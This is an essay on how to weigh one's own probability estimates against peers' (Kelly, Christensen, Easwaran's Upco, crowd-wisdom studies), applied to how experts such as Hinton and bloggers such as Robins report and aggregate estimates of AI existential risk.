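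Kelly's view fits less well with the idea that an impression is a seeming, although in some cases a seeming is the core evidence. Kelly describes two people who watch the end of a close horse race from equally good positions. To one it looks as if Horse A has won, and to the other it looks as if Horse B has. Neither has anything to go on except how the finish looked. Once they compare notes, there is one appearance on each side, and Kelly agrees with the conciliationists that they should suspend judgment.

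The forecasters can still go back to their records. If a colleague asks the second forecaster why anyone should give weight to the 40%, then on Kelly's view the forecaster should check them. The records will turn out to support 17%, and the 40% will then deserve no more weight than the opinion of one usually reliable person who misread a table.

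## How an impression counts as evidence

When a usually reliable forecaster puts the probability of the catastrophe at 40%, anyone who hears the estimate learns something about the catastrophe. It is less clear that the forecaster learns anything from it, because they worked it out from records and arguments they already had.

Suppose the forecaster began at 10%, or odds of 1:9, because about one in ten similar dangers had ended in catastrophe. The records and arguments then multiplied the odds by six, raising them to 2:3, or 40%. Now the forecaster thinks that a careful person has looked at this question and got 40%, and that this is evidence too. Multiplying the odds by six again makes them 4:1, or 80%. Doing it once more gives 96%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the catastrophe since reaching 40%.

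Kelly compares opinions to transcripts in court. If a letter is lost, a transcript can show what its author meant, but courts won't admit the transcript when they have the letter itself. Kelly wasn't sure this comparison holds for other people's opinions, and a second reader can catch what the first missed. It fits a person's own opinion much better, since the 40% came from that person's reading of the records and can't be used to correct it.

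*Epistemic conservatism* allows people to go on believing what they already believe until they have a reason to stop, but as usually understood it doesn't support counting one's own opinion as evidence. Kelly notes that conservatives usually mean that an existing belief doesn't need a reason, not that it provides one. If the forecaster came to distrust the records, "I already think it's 40%" would be a poor argument for keeping that estimate.

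### Counting it once

The forecaster can avoid double-counting by starting from the 40% and adjusting it for the colleagues' figures, which makes the impression a starting point rather than evidence. Alternatively, the forecaster can go back to the 10% and treat all four figures, including the 40%, as evidence. The forecaster must then stop counting the records and the three steps separately, because the 40% already reflects them.

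To compare these methods, suppose that all four people started at 10% and then studied different evidence. The colleague who ended at 10% found nothing that changed the odds. Each colleague who ended at 5% found evidence that multiplied the odds by 9/19, or slightly less than half.

| Method | Starting odds | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from one's own view | 2:3 | 9/19 × 9/19 × 1 | 13.0% |
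| Treat all four views as readings | 1:9 | 6 × 9/19 × 9/19 × 1 | 13.0% |
| Do both at once | 2:3 | 6 × 9/19 × 9/19 × 1 | 47.3% |

The consistent methods agree because each counts everyone's evidence once. The mistake in the last row more than triples the answer, although every step looks reasonable.

The agreement depends on the forecaster taking the 40% at face value. Suppose again that events to which the forecaster gave 40% have happened only a quarter of the time. Treated as a reading, the 40% should then move the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, a factor of three instead of six, and the final answer falls to 7.0%. Someone who starts from their own view has to make the same correction by starting at 25%, which Christensen calls an independent hypothetical credence. The correction is easier to remember when people think of their opinion as a reading, because people usually ask how accurate an instrument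 is before relying on it.

### Learning what one thinks

Lasonen-Aarnio argues in *Is evidence about one's own doxastic states inert?* that people can learn from their own beliefs and credences much as they learn from other people's. The argument assumes that people don't always know exactly how confident they are.

One example is Chandra, who has spent his life predicting elections. A trustworthy angel tells him that he tends to underestimate candidates running for a second term. He then learns that he is 80% confident that Obama will win a second term. It seems he should raise this figure, perhaps to 87.5%. He hadn't already done so because he wasn't sure what his credence was. He thought there was a 90% chance that it was 80%, which he would correct to 87.5%, and a 10% chance that it was about 11%, which he would correct to 12.5%. Weighted by their chances, the two corrected figures average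 80%.

In another example, you are one of several vegetarian tourists in a Paris bistro, trying to work out whether the owner is about to serve you bone marrow soup. You have all heard the same rapid French. You learn that one member of the party is confident that the soup is coming and another is confident that it isn't, and you take both opinions into account. Then you discover that the second person is you. If your own opinion could never be evidence for you, you should now ignore it and become more confident that the soup is coming. Lasonen-Aarnio finds it bizarre that an opinion should stop counting as evidence just because it turns out to be yours.

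These examples make a good case that an impression *can* be evidence for the person who has it. But Chandra and the tourist don't know what they think until someone tells them, whereas the forecaster has just worked out the 40% and may already be relying on it. The tourist has already counted each opinion once, as a reading, so finding out whose they were should change nothing. Christensen's diner has also counted the opinion once, by relying on the sum, so noticing that the sum came to $43 should change nothing either.

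### Thermometers and truthometers

Roger White asks in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) whether you should regard your own opinions as a third party would, like the reading on one of two thermometers. If so, it seems you can't reasonably trust your own convictions over somebody else's unless you already have reason to think you are more reliable. The forecaster has no such reason, so the 40% would get the same weight as each of the other figures.

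The philosopher David Enoch objects that nobody can treat themselves as just a "truthometer", a device with a certain probability of getting things right. When the forecaster judges how reliable a colleague is, much of the evidence is the colleague's track record, and the forecaster has to use their own beliefs to decide which of the colleague's past claims were correct. So the forecaster can't keep their own point of view out of the comparison. From that point of view, the current disagreement looks like another mistake to add to the colleague's record. Enoch concludes that, unless there is some special reason not to, people may trust themselves somewhat more than a peer when they disagree.

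The forecaster has to use some beliefs to judge the colleagues, but these needn't include the disputed one. If all four people have predicted floods before, and everyone agrees about which floods happened, the forecaster can score all their predictions against the same facts. If the forecaster instead marked people down whenever they disagreed with the forecaster's own predictions, the forecaster would get a perfect score even if some of those predictions were wrong.

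This reply is less helpful to people like Ann and Beth, who have no list of past moral questions with agreed answers to score each other by.

Enoch also seems right that nobody can treat themselves only as a thermometer. A forecaster who treats all four figures as readings still has to decide how much weight to give each. If they treat that decision as another reading, they then have to decide how much weight to give it, and so on. At some point they have to rely on their own reasoning without first measuring how reliable it is.

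*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues for a different limit, which is that treating one's reasoning like any other instrument can't coherently accommodate rational uncertainty about what rationality requires. A forecaster who suspects a multiplication error can ask how often such calculations go wrong. It is less clear what to do if the forecaster is also unsure how to use an instrument's readings.

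These limits affect who weighs the four figures, but they don't give the forecaster's own figure more weight. The forecaster has to use their own judgment to combine the figures, and can still conclude that all four deserve the same weight.

### Four figures and several answers

Even then, the forecaster has to choose a rule for combining them.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 15.0% |
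| Geometric mean of the odds | 10.7% |
| Multiply independent evidence, everyone having started at 10% | 13.0% |
| Multiply independent evidence, everyone having started at 5% | 58.5% |

These rules give the same result no matter whose figure is whose. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) regard this as the essence of giving peers equal weight, and the plain average as only one way to do it. Their ideal is to treat other people's opinions as evidence and update on them using Bayes' theorem, but this would require so many prior opinions that people need shortcuts. Someone with two peers and two yes-or-no questions would need probabilities for over 300,000 possibilities, even if the peers gave their credences only in tenths.

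The plain average is the easiest shortcut, but it can give different answers depending on whether people average their totals or their values for each step. Suppose the forecaster and one colleague both give the dangerous conditions a 0.8 chance of arising. The forecaster puts the other two steps at 0.7 each, for a total of about 39%, while the colleague puts them at 0.25 each, for a total of 5%. Averaging the totals gives about 22%, but averaging the values for each step and then multiplying gives 18%. Taking geometric means of the odds doesn't solve this problem, since it gives about 16% when applied to the totals and 18% when applied to the steps.

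Easwaran and colleagues describe a related fault, using two coin tosses. One person thinks each toss has a 1/3 chance of heads, another thinks 2/3, and both are sure the tosses don't affect each other. When they average their probabilities for the four possible outcomes, two heads and two tails each get 5/18, and the two mixed outcomes get 4/18 each. If the first toss then lands heads, their new probability for heads on the second is 5/9. If they had seen the first toss before averaging, they would have arrived at 1/2.

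This isn't always a fault. If one of the two people must be right about the coins, a head on the first toss is a reason to think the one who said 2/3 is right, so heads should become more likely on the second toss. The average goes wrong when people use it as a compromise, perhaps because they now think they were both somewhat wrong.

**The geometric mean of the odds** multiplies the four odds and takes the fourth root:

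(2/3 × 1/19 × 1/19 × 1/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.12

Odds of 0.12 to 1 equal a probability of 10.7%. The geometric mean works with ratios, so it is more sensitive than the plain average to differences between small probabilities. If one colleague said 0.5% instead of 5%, the plain average would fall only from 15% to 13.9%, while the geometric mean would fall from 10.7% to 6.2%. That seems an advantage, because one in 20 and one in 200 are very different risks. But it also gives overconfident colleagues a lot of influence. If one colleague said the catastrophe was impossible, the result would be zero whatever the other three thought.

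**Multiplication** treats each figure as a report of separate evidence. The last two rows of the table use the same four figures and differ only in where everyone started. If that was 10%, the two colleagues at 5% found evidence against the catastrophe. If it was 5%, they found nothing either way, and the colleague at 10% found evidence *for* it, which roughly doubled the odds. The forecaster's evidence multiplied the odds by nearly 13. Nobody found any evidence against the catastrophe, so together they should think it more likely than any of them did alone:

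1/19 × 38/3 × 19/9 = 38/27, or 58.5%

### Ending up outside the range

Easwaran and colleagues use the term *synergy* for cases where learning another person's confidence should make you more confident than either of you was before. In an example they take from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a certain dose is right and learns that an equally qualified colleague, who worked it out separately, is 96% confident. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, but it seems that the doctor should become more confident, because a second person has checked the dose and agrees. Or suppose you and a friend watch a close race and each of you is 80% confident that Horse A won. After telling each other this, you should both be more than 80% confident, provided that your friend is more likely to be 80% confident that Horse A won if it did win than if it didn't.

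The rule they propose is called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If two people have credences *p* and *q*, both should move to:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This gives 99.9% for the doctors and 94% for the race. The rule follows from a simple assumption about how opinions relate to the truth. Suppose your friend rounds to the nearest tenth, and has a 9/55 chance of saying 0.9 if the claim is true and a 1/55 chance if it is false, an 8/55 chance of saying 0.8 if it is true and a 2/55 chance if it is false, and so on. An answer of 0.9 then multiplies your odds by nine, and an answer of 0.5 doesn't change them.

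On this assumption, any answer below 50% is evidence against the claim. That is reasonable for a race between two evenly matched horses, but it would badly mislead the forecaster. Applied to 40%, 5%, 5% and 10%, the simple rule gives about 0.02%, although nobody in the group answered below 5%. The rule also fails for an ordinary die. If two people each think a six has a one in six chance, both would have to lower this to one in 26 under the rule, even though neither has learned anything from the other.

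Easwaran and colleagues offer the simple version only for people whose evidence is completely independent, and they adapt it for people who share background knowledge. The calculations in the table adjust in a similar way, counting the shared starting point once instead of four times.

Others have defended parts of this approach. *A Higher-Order Approach to Disagreement* (2017) argues that giving a peer equal weight usually doesn't mean splitting the difference, and counts synergy as an advantage of its own version. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that multiplication can work so well for opinions about an objective chance, such as a coin's bias, because it in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. So if two people have watched different tosses of the same bent coin, each can learn from the other's opinion without hearing how the other's tosses came out.

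But if both people watched the *same* tosses, multiplying would count every toss twice. The forecaster's group has this problem if all four people read the same safeguard records. Their figures then differ because they interpret the records differently, not because each knows something the others don't, and 58.5% would be badly wrong. Some kind of average is more sensible because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Most real groups are somewhere in between, with some shared evidence and some of their own. Choosing a rule therefore requires more than the four figures. It also requires knowing what probability each person started from and how much of their evidence overlaps. The 15% is a reasonable default for people who have seen much the same evidence, but it isn't the only answer that treats all four equally.

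### Mixing impressions with final credences

All these rules need numbers of the same kind. Suppose a stranger asks the four people for one figure each and averages the answers. The colleagues give their impressions, which are 5%, 5% and 10%, but the forecaster, who wants to give the best available estimate, says 15%. The stranger's average is 8.75%.

The forecaster's 15% was already an average of the forecaster's own impression and three colleagues' estimates. In the stranger's average, the forecaster's impression therefore counts for only one sixteenth, and each colleague's estimate counts for five sixteenths. If the forecaster had reported an impression of 40% instead, the stranger's average would have been 15%.

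Everyone could report a final credence instead. If all four people have averaged the same impressions, they will all say 15%, and averaging their reports will still give 15%. But if all four had started at 10%, multiplied their evidence and reached 13%, a stranger who multiplied their reports as four separate findings would get 27%, counting the same evidence four times.

*Six Roles for Inclination* gives an example of the same mistake. Two doctors, Ash and Violet, are equally good at diagnosis, but when they disagree, Ash always suspends judgment and Violet never changes her mind. They see the same patient, and Ash concludes that the patient has a certain condition while Violet concludes that the patient doesn't. After they compare notes, the patient hears that Ash is undecided and Violet is sure it isn't that condition, and naturally sides with Violet. But Ash is undecided only because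 of what Violet said, so the patient has counted Violet's judgment twice. If Ash had initially put the chance of the condition at 80% and Violet at 20%, the patient would be averaging 50% and 20% to get 35%, when the two original diagnoses average to 50%.

Barnett concludes from this that if a patient plans to weigh two doctors' opinions equally, the second doctor may do better to report an independent assessment than a view that already takes account of the first doctor's. A patient who tells the second doctor what the first one said can also ask for an independent assessment. This advice doesn't depend on whether Christensen or Kelly is right about peers, because their dispute is about people who have the evidence themselves. Everyone agrees that a patient who doesn't have it should listen to both doctors.

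### Voting for an answer you think is wrong

Groups that vote can also gain from using impressions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that larger juries are more reliable if they decide a yes-or-no question by majority, each juror is right more than half the time, and the jurors vote independently. Barnett compares the jurors to coins weighted towards heads. If each coin lands heads two times out of three, a majority of three coins will land heads 74% of the time, and a majority of eleven will land heads 88% of the time.

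The logic team, in which Violet is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 75% of the time, works in a similar way. There are two ways for the team to get the right answer:

- If Violet is right, at least two of the other four must also be right. The chance of this is 243/256, or about 95%.
- If Violet is wrong, at least three of the other four must be right. The chance of this is 189/256, or about 74%.

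0.9 × 243/256 + 0.1 × 189/256 ≈ 0.93

If everyone copies Violet, the figure is 90%.

According to *Six Roles for Inclination*, these figures mean that Ash should vote for her own answer after seeing that Violet's is different. In fact, if nobody else copies, the team will be right about 93% of the time whichever of the two answers she votes for. Her vote matters only when the other four are split two against two, so that Ash and two ordinary members have reached one answer, while Violet and one ordinary member have reached the other. An ordinary member is right three times as often as wrong, and Violet is right nine times as often as wrong. The odds are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 for Ash's answer against 9 × 3 for Violet's, or 27 to 27.

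The team drops to 90% when a second person copies Violet, because the three of them then form a majority and the other two members' votes can't change the result.

If Violet is a little less reliable, Ash has a reason to vote for her own answer. Suppose Violet is right 85% of the time. The odds in a tied vote are 27 to 17 in favour of Ash's answer. The team is right about 92% of the time if everyone votes independently, 90% if only Ash copies Violet, and 85% if everyone does. But Barnett agrees that Ash should copy Violet if Violet were right 99% of the time and Ash only 60%.

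None of this gives Ash a reason to *believe* her own answer. If Violet is right 85% of the time and Ash knows only that Violet disagrees, the chance that Ash is right is only about 35%. Her answer is more likely to be right than Violet's only if two other members also reached it, which is the only situation in which her vote affects the outcome. In his earlier discussion of the team, Barnett says a person's overall confidence is "no sure guide" to the view they should put forward as their own.

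### What happens when people see each other's answers

People often hear each other's views before giving their own. Kelly points out that a handful of people who reach a belief independently can be better evidence for it than many millions who share it but didn't reach it independently. But this doesn't mean that groups always do worse when their members influence each other, and experiments have had mixed results.

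In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions with numerical answers, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the average answer, some saw every answer, and some saw neither. Seeing other answers brought the students' answers closer together without making the group as a whole more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so the range would have given an outsider a worse idea of where the truth lay. Even so, the students became more confident. Simon Farrell replied that individual students' answers did improve on average, as one would expect if people with wild guesses move towards the middle.

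Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and asked them for numerical estimates. In some groups, everyone was equally well connected and saw the average answer of a few others. In other groups, one person was at the centre, and the rest saw only that person's answer. People in a control condition saw no one else's answer. In the equally connected groups, the average became more accurate even though the answers grew more alike, because people whose first answers were good tended to change them less, which pulled the average towards them. In the groups with one person at the centre, the others moved towards that person's answer, and the group was more likely to become less accurate.

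Zhi Da and Xing Huang's *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020) is closer to the forecaster's situation. It studied Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs predict companies' earnings. Users who looked at more public information, including other users' forecasts, made better predictions but gave less weight to what they knew privately. This made the group's combined forecast worse, because it included less of that private knowledge. Da and Huang worked with the website to hide information from randomly chosen users, which made the combined forecast more accurate. The website then started hiding other people's forecasts until users had made their own.

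This is much like the choice between 15% and 40%. A user who takes account of other people's forecasts is more likely to be right, just as the forecaster expects 15% to be a better guide than 40%. But someone combining many forecasts needs each person to contribute what the others don't have.

Discussing a question can help people more than seeing each other's estimates. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and tried to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. In a discussion, people can explain how they reached a figure, and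 others can use their method if it is better. By Aird's definition, a view that changes for this reason is still an independent impression.

So the forecaster's group should still talk. Its members could write down 40%, 5%, 5% and 10%, go through each other's reasons, and then write down new impressions. If the forecaster now says 11%, the group can ask why. If a colleague has produced records showing that the safeguards usually work, the group has gained evidence. If the forecaster can only say that 40% began to feel too high, the group may have lost one of its four independent impressions.

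## Reporting a personal estimate of AI risk

In June 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, posted a question-and-answer session with Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton put the existential risk from AI at more than 50%, but added that he doesn't say so because other people think the risk is lower. He said a plausible figure that accounted for "the opinions of everybody I know" would be more like 10 to 20%.

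Getting from the first figure to the second takes a lot of deference. Suppose Hinton's own figure is exactly 50% and the people he had in mind average 5%. A weighted average falls between 10% and 20% only if he gives his own view between 11% and 33% of the weight. The forecaster with three trusted colleagues gives their own view 25%.

### How the two figures travelled

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only Hinton's "more than 50 percent" and introduces it as one of his "personal estimates". The page's notes correct a different number from the video, because Hinton had overstated how confident Yudkowsky is of disaster, but they don't mention the 10 to 20%.

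News outlets have tended to do the opposite. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gave Hinton's estimate as 10–20% and did not mention a higher one. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* also gives 10–20%, within three decades. At least one public list of such estimates includes both the 10–20% figure, labelled "all-things-considered", and the higher one, labelled "independent impression".

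None of these quotations is false, but someone who has read only the book's website will think Hinton expects a catastrophe, while someone who has read only Axios will think he reached 10–20% through his own study of the question. An Axios reader who then averages that figure with those of the sceptics Hinton had already deferred to will count the sceptics twice, which is how the stranger in the earlier example arrived at 8.75%.

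### Deference and other corrections

People who work on AI safety call a figure like Hinton's a "P(doom)". When someone asked online whether people give their independent impression or their all-things-considered belief, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that he gives his independent impression, and that the two are pretty similar for him.

The questioner had used "betting odds" to mean an all-things-considered credence, but one reader took the phrase literally. The reader thought a bettor should ignore every outcome in which the bettor dies, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. The test with the one-dollar ticket does have this limit, since the ticket would be worthless to the forecaster if the catastrophe killed everyone. Other decisions are a better guide to someone's estimate of extinction risk, such as which research they would fund or how much they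 put into a pension.

A person's two estimates of AI risk can differ even without deference to others, because one of them may allow for the person's own ignorance. One critic of P(doom) says they can't tell a detailed story in which the development of superintelligence goes well. In that sense their figure is 100%, and they recommend this number to anyone calculating an average. Their other figure, which allows for their own ignorance, is much lower.

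But a forecaster can allow for ignorance without considering anyone else's opinion, so by Aird's definition the lower figure can still be an independent impression. It is also the better figure to average. If the forecaster had said 100% instead of 40%, the plain average of the four figures would have been 30%, and the geometric mean of the odds would have been 100% whatever the colleagues thought.

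Liam Robins, a blogger, has published enough of his working to show how easily the two kinds of correction get mixed up. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, assigned probabilities to a list of claims that would each be a reason to expect no catastrophe, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon. Combining them gave a 30.63% chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. Robins then multiplied this by three further numbers:

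- 0.75, because earlier predictions of humanity's doom have all failed.
- 0.2, because superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, thought the risk was tiny.
- 0.6, because AI developers and top officials weren't behaving like people who expected AI to kill them.

Eleven days later Robins revised the post and changed its title to match a new result of 3.38%. The show notes to his debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira link to that version. In August 2026 he published a sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

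| | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | 6 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the list of claims | 30.63% | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| Adjustment | × 0.09 | × 0.09 | 60% weight on superforecasters' 0.88% |
| Final figure | 2.76% | 3.38% | 17.42% |

In the 2025 versions, only the 0.2 and the 0.6 reflect deference. The developers hadn't stated their opinions, but Robins inferred them from the developers' behaviour and counted them. The 0.75 comes from Robins's own reading of history, so it belongs in the impression. The impression in the first version was therefore about 23%, not 31%.

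The superforecasters' figure also deserved less deference than it got. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the 22-participant project that produced it. A "concerned" group of experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. One of Robins's readers pointed out that the project had sought out sceptics, so their figure was a poor guide to superforecasters' views in general.

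Robins called the three multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies odds, and he applied them to a probability. Another reader noticed that this capped his answer at 9%, even if the list of claims had made doom certain. Applied to the odds, the same factors turn 30.63% into 3.8%, which is close to his 2.76%. But they turn 99% into 90%, while his method gives 8.9%.

Most of the increase in Robins's final estimate between 2025 and 2026 came from discounting the figure from his list of claims less heavily, as he explains himself, though the titles alone might suggest that he had found alarming evidence. That figure rose by less than five percentage points, to 42.22%, and the old multipliers would have reduced it to 3.8%. Robins deferred less, but he also dropped the 0.75 multiplier for failed predictions of doom, which was not a form of deference. If he had kept it, the new final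 figure would have been about 13%. He also admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. A geometric mean of the odds with the same weights gives about 5%.

The 2026 figure is also odd because it gives no weight to AI developers, whose opinions had lowered the estimate when they seemed unworried. By 2026 many of them were warning of disaster, but Robins had decided that deferring to them was a mistake. He may be right that they are poor judges, but a figure that leaves out so many informed people is an impression adjusted for one group's opinions rather than a fully all-things-considered estimate.

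Many public estimates come without reasoning that readers can examine. In September 2026, for example, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, then publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, saying "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Fox Business, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Fortune (2026) reports the same estimate.

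Hubinger had just written about what "we" believe, so he may have used "personally" only to distinguish his own view from his colleagues'. The word doesn't show whether his estimate is an independent impression or already takes other people's views into account. If it is an impression, his final figure could be lower because of outside sceptics or higher because of worried colleagues. Anyone who repeats the estimate should not label it as either kind unless Hubinger says more.

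### What "my number is 40%" asserts

The experts quoted in If Anyone Builds It seem to be doing different things when they give a number. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio "got around, like, 20 percent", which sounds like the result of a calculation. His inputs reportedly included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would turn it against humanity. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he presumably took something else into account or rounded down.

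Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, speaking off the top of her head, put her chance of dying from AI before 2100 at "like 20 percent or something". Her answer is close to a report of how things seem to her. When an interviewer offered Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, a range of 10% to 90%, Leike said he would probably give the same range. He may have held that view for years, or he may have taken it from the interviewer's numbers.

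Some figures may express uncertainty rather than an estimate. Axios says that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm. One forum user suspects that 5% is popular because it means "can't rule it out", and asks why so few people who are that uncertain choose 0.1%.

If the forecaster says "my number is 40%", this could mean that the forecaster is 40% confident of the catastrophe, that a 40% chance seems right, or that the forecaster's own reasoning comes to 40%. The first is false, the second is doubtful because the forecaster got the figure by multiplying, and the third is true. Neither "my" nor "think" shows which is meant. Hinton said he "actually" thought the risk was over 50%, yet offered 10 to 20% as the plausible figure. A listener can find out whether the figure is the forecaster's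 actual confidence by asking, "Is that the figure you would act on?"

An unlabelled number misleads people when the speaker's two figures are far apart and the listener uses the wrong one. Shah's are close enough that confusing them would do little harm. But a minister who hears "40%" and assumes it is the forecaster's credence will think the forecaster is nearly three times as worried as they are. Someone combining estimates who hears "15%" and takes it for the forecaster's impression will put that impression far too low.

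Most people who ask how likely a disaster is want to know what to expect, so a speaker who gives only one figure should normally give the final one. Hinton's reluctance to mention the higher figure follows this rule. If every expert did the same, though, the public might see a dozen estimates between 10% and 20% without knowing whether the experts had reached them separately or copied one another.

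### Saying what one doesn't believe

Philosophers call the rules about when it is proper to say something *norms of assertion*. A simple candidate is that people should assert only what they believe. Sanford Goldberg's account of philosophy allows an exception for speculation, but only if speculators think their claim is more likely than not. This exception doesn't cover the forecaster, who doesn't think that a catastrophe is more likely than not, or even that 40% is probably the right figure.

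Zach Barnett's work suggests a more useful exception. Pat can sincerely defend physicalism because it looks right to her when she sets disagreement aside. This is honest partly because other philosophers understand what she is doing and know that she might not bet on physicalism. If the forecaster and the colleagues have agreed to exchange impressions, the forecaster can tell them "40%" without labelling it as an impression, but would need the label on television.

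Plakias (2022) argues in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* that philosophers needn't believe what they publish. A rule requiring belief would put humble people and conciliationists at a disadvantage, since they are more likely to see disagreement as a reason for doubt, but would hardly affect arrogant people. Plakias also thinks the author's belief shouldn't matter much to readers, because a paper is supposed to give them the evidence directly. For the same reason, a reviewer who recommends a paper and then learns that its author has just defended the opposite view should be surprised but shouldn't change the recommendation.

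This is a good defence of an essay arguing for 40%, but a poor one of the bare number, which comes with no evidence for anyone to check. The philosopher Will Fleisher, one of the critics Plakias answers, distinguishes claims meant to start a productive debate from claims meant to add to the shared evidence. Readers tend to accept the second kind because they trust the author, so Fleisher thinks authors must believe them. Plakias doubts that the distinction holds up, since most papers contain both kinds, but a percentage in a headline is clearly there for readers to take on trust.

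Another critic, Sarıhan, objects to authors who hide a substantive reason for not believing their own claims. The forecaster has such a reason, because three trusted colleagues give much lower figures. Saying only "40%" would withhold this evidence, which the forecaster could disclose by saying "40% by my own reasoning, but three people I trust are far lower."

Speakers also risk persuading themselves. Plakias cites evidence of "advocacy bias", in which people who defend a position become more convinced of it and worse at spotting its flaws. A forecaster who spends a year giving talks as "the 40% person" may find that their final credence has risen from 15% without any new evidence.

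### What each view would have the forecaster report

On David Christensen's view, the forecaster believes 15% and should say so to anyone who wants advice. The 40% is for people forming their own estimates, who will also need the forecaster's track record to correct for it.

Christensen's independence principle also restricts how the forecaster may explain the weights. Robins now trusts superforecasters less, partly because they gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. That is a fair reason because nobody disputes the result, but it wouldn't be fair to conclude that superforecasters must be biased because their estimate of doom is so low.

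On Thomas Kelly's view, two figures and a track record still leave out the forecaster's reasons, which matter. The first forecaster and the second, who misread the column headings, could both report "40%, or 15% after counting my colleagues" and have equally good records, yet the evidence supports a higher final figure for the first. Readers could discover this only by seeing the three values and the records behind them. So forecasters should publish their reasons too, as Robins did. Readers could then object to particular multipliers, which they couldn't have done if given only the 2.76%.

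The critic who couldn't imagine a good outcome gives an example of how much a bare number can leave out. A born pessimist starts out thinking, for no good reason, that the odds of human extinction are 99 to 1. Learning of a promising safety technique lowers the pessimist's estimate to 9 to 1. If the pessimist then reports only "90%", listeners can't tell that the evidence made extinction seem less likely.

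A pessimist puts the risk of extinction at 90%, and a listener puts it at 10%. The pessimist's only evidence was good news, which divided the pessimist's odds of extinction by 11. If the listener hadn't heard this news and agrees about its strength, the listener's odds should fall from 1:9 to 1:99, or 1%. Averaging the two figures would instead raise the listener's estimate to 50%.

Under phenomenal conservatism, if 40% seems right to the forecaster, and the colleagues' emails have not yet arrived, the forecaster may believe the figure and report it as a belief, because nothing defeats the impression. Once the emails arrive, the forecaster knows of a defeater and should mention it along with the figure.

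On Michael Huemer's version of the view, a stranger's figure has no weight without evidence of reliability, so the listener should ask for the arguments. If the listener follows them and they seem right, the listener has a seeming of their own. The view is also a reason to give a range, since one exact percentage seems right to few people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, may have been describing his state of mind accurately in 2011 when he put the chance of human extinction at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

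### What the surveys ask for

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. Its 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Researchers had to decide whether to take other people's opinions into account, so the results probably mix impressions with final credences. If many respondents had moved towards a few famous estimates, the survey counted those estimates many times. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, had argued in 2017 for keeping track of impressions separately.

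Other people's numbers can also affect answers without anyone deciding to defer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It also describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see feedback from the group and answer again. The first-round answers are close to impressions and the last-round answers are closer to final credences, so publishing both would give readers both kinds of figure.

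In 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his questions, which begin "How likely do you think it is", a phrase as ambiguous as "my number". The questions are about the future's value being "drastically less than it could have been", so an answer of 30% might include many outcomes in which nobody dies.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The reward for accuracy gave participants a reason to use everything they knew, including what other participants thought, so it favoured final credences on any question the organisers could score, however the question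 was worded. The organisers can't pay out on extinction, so it is less clear whether the answers to questions about extinction were also final credences.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly answer new questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says it tracks their "quantified beliefs", which suggests that their answers are final credences. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers from May and June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

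Neither figure is the median expert's overall forecast, because each assumes a particular speed of progress. A comment on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* warns that people will quote a conditional estimate as if it were unconditional. Writing "Experts give AI catastrophe a 10% chance" would be an example of that mistake.

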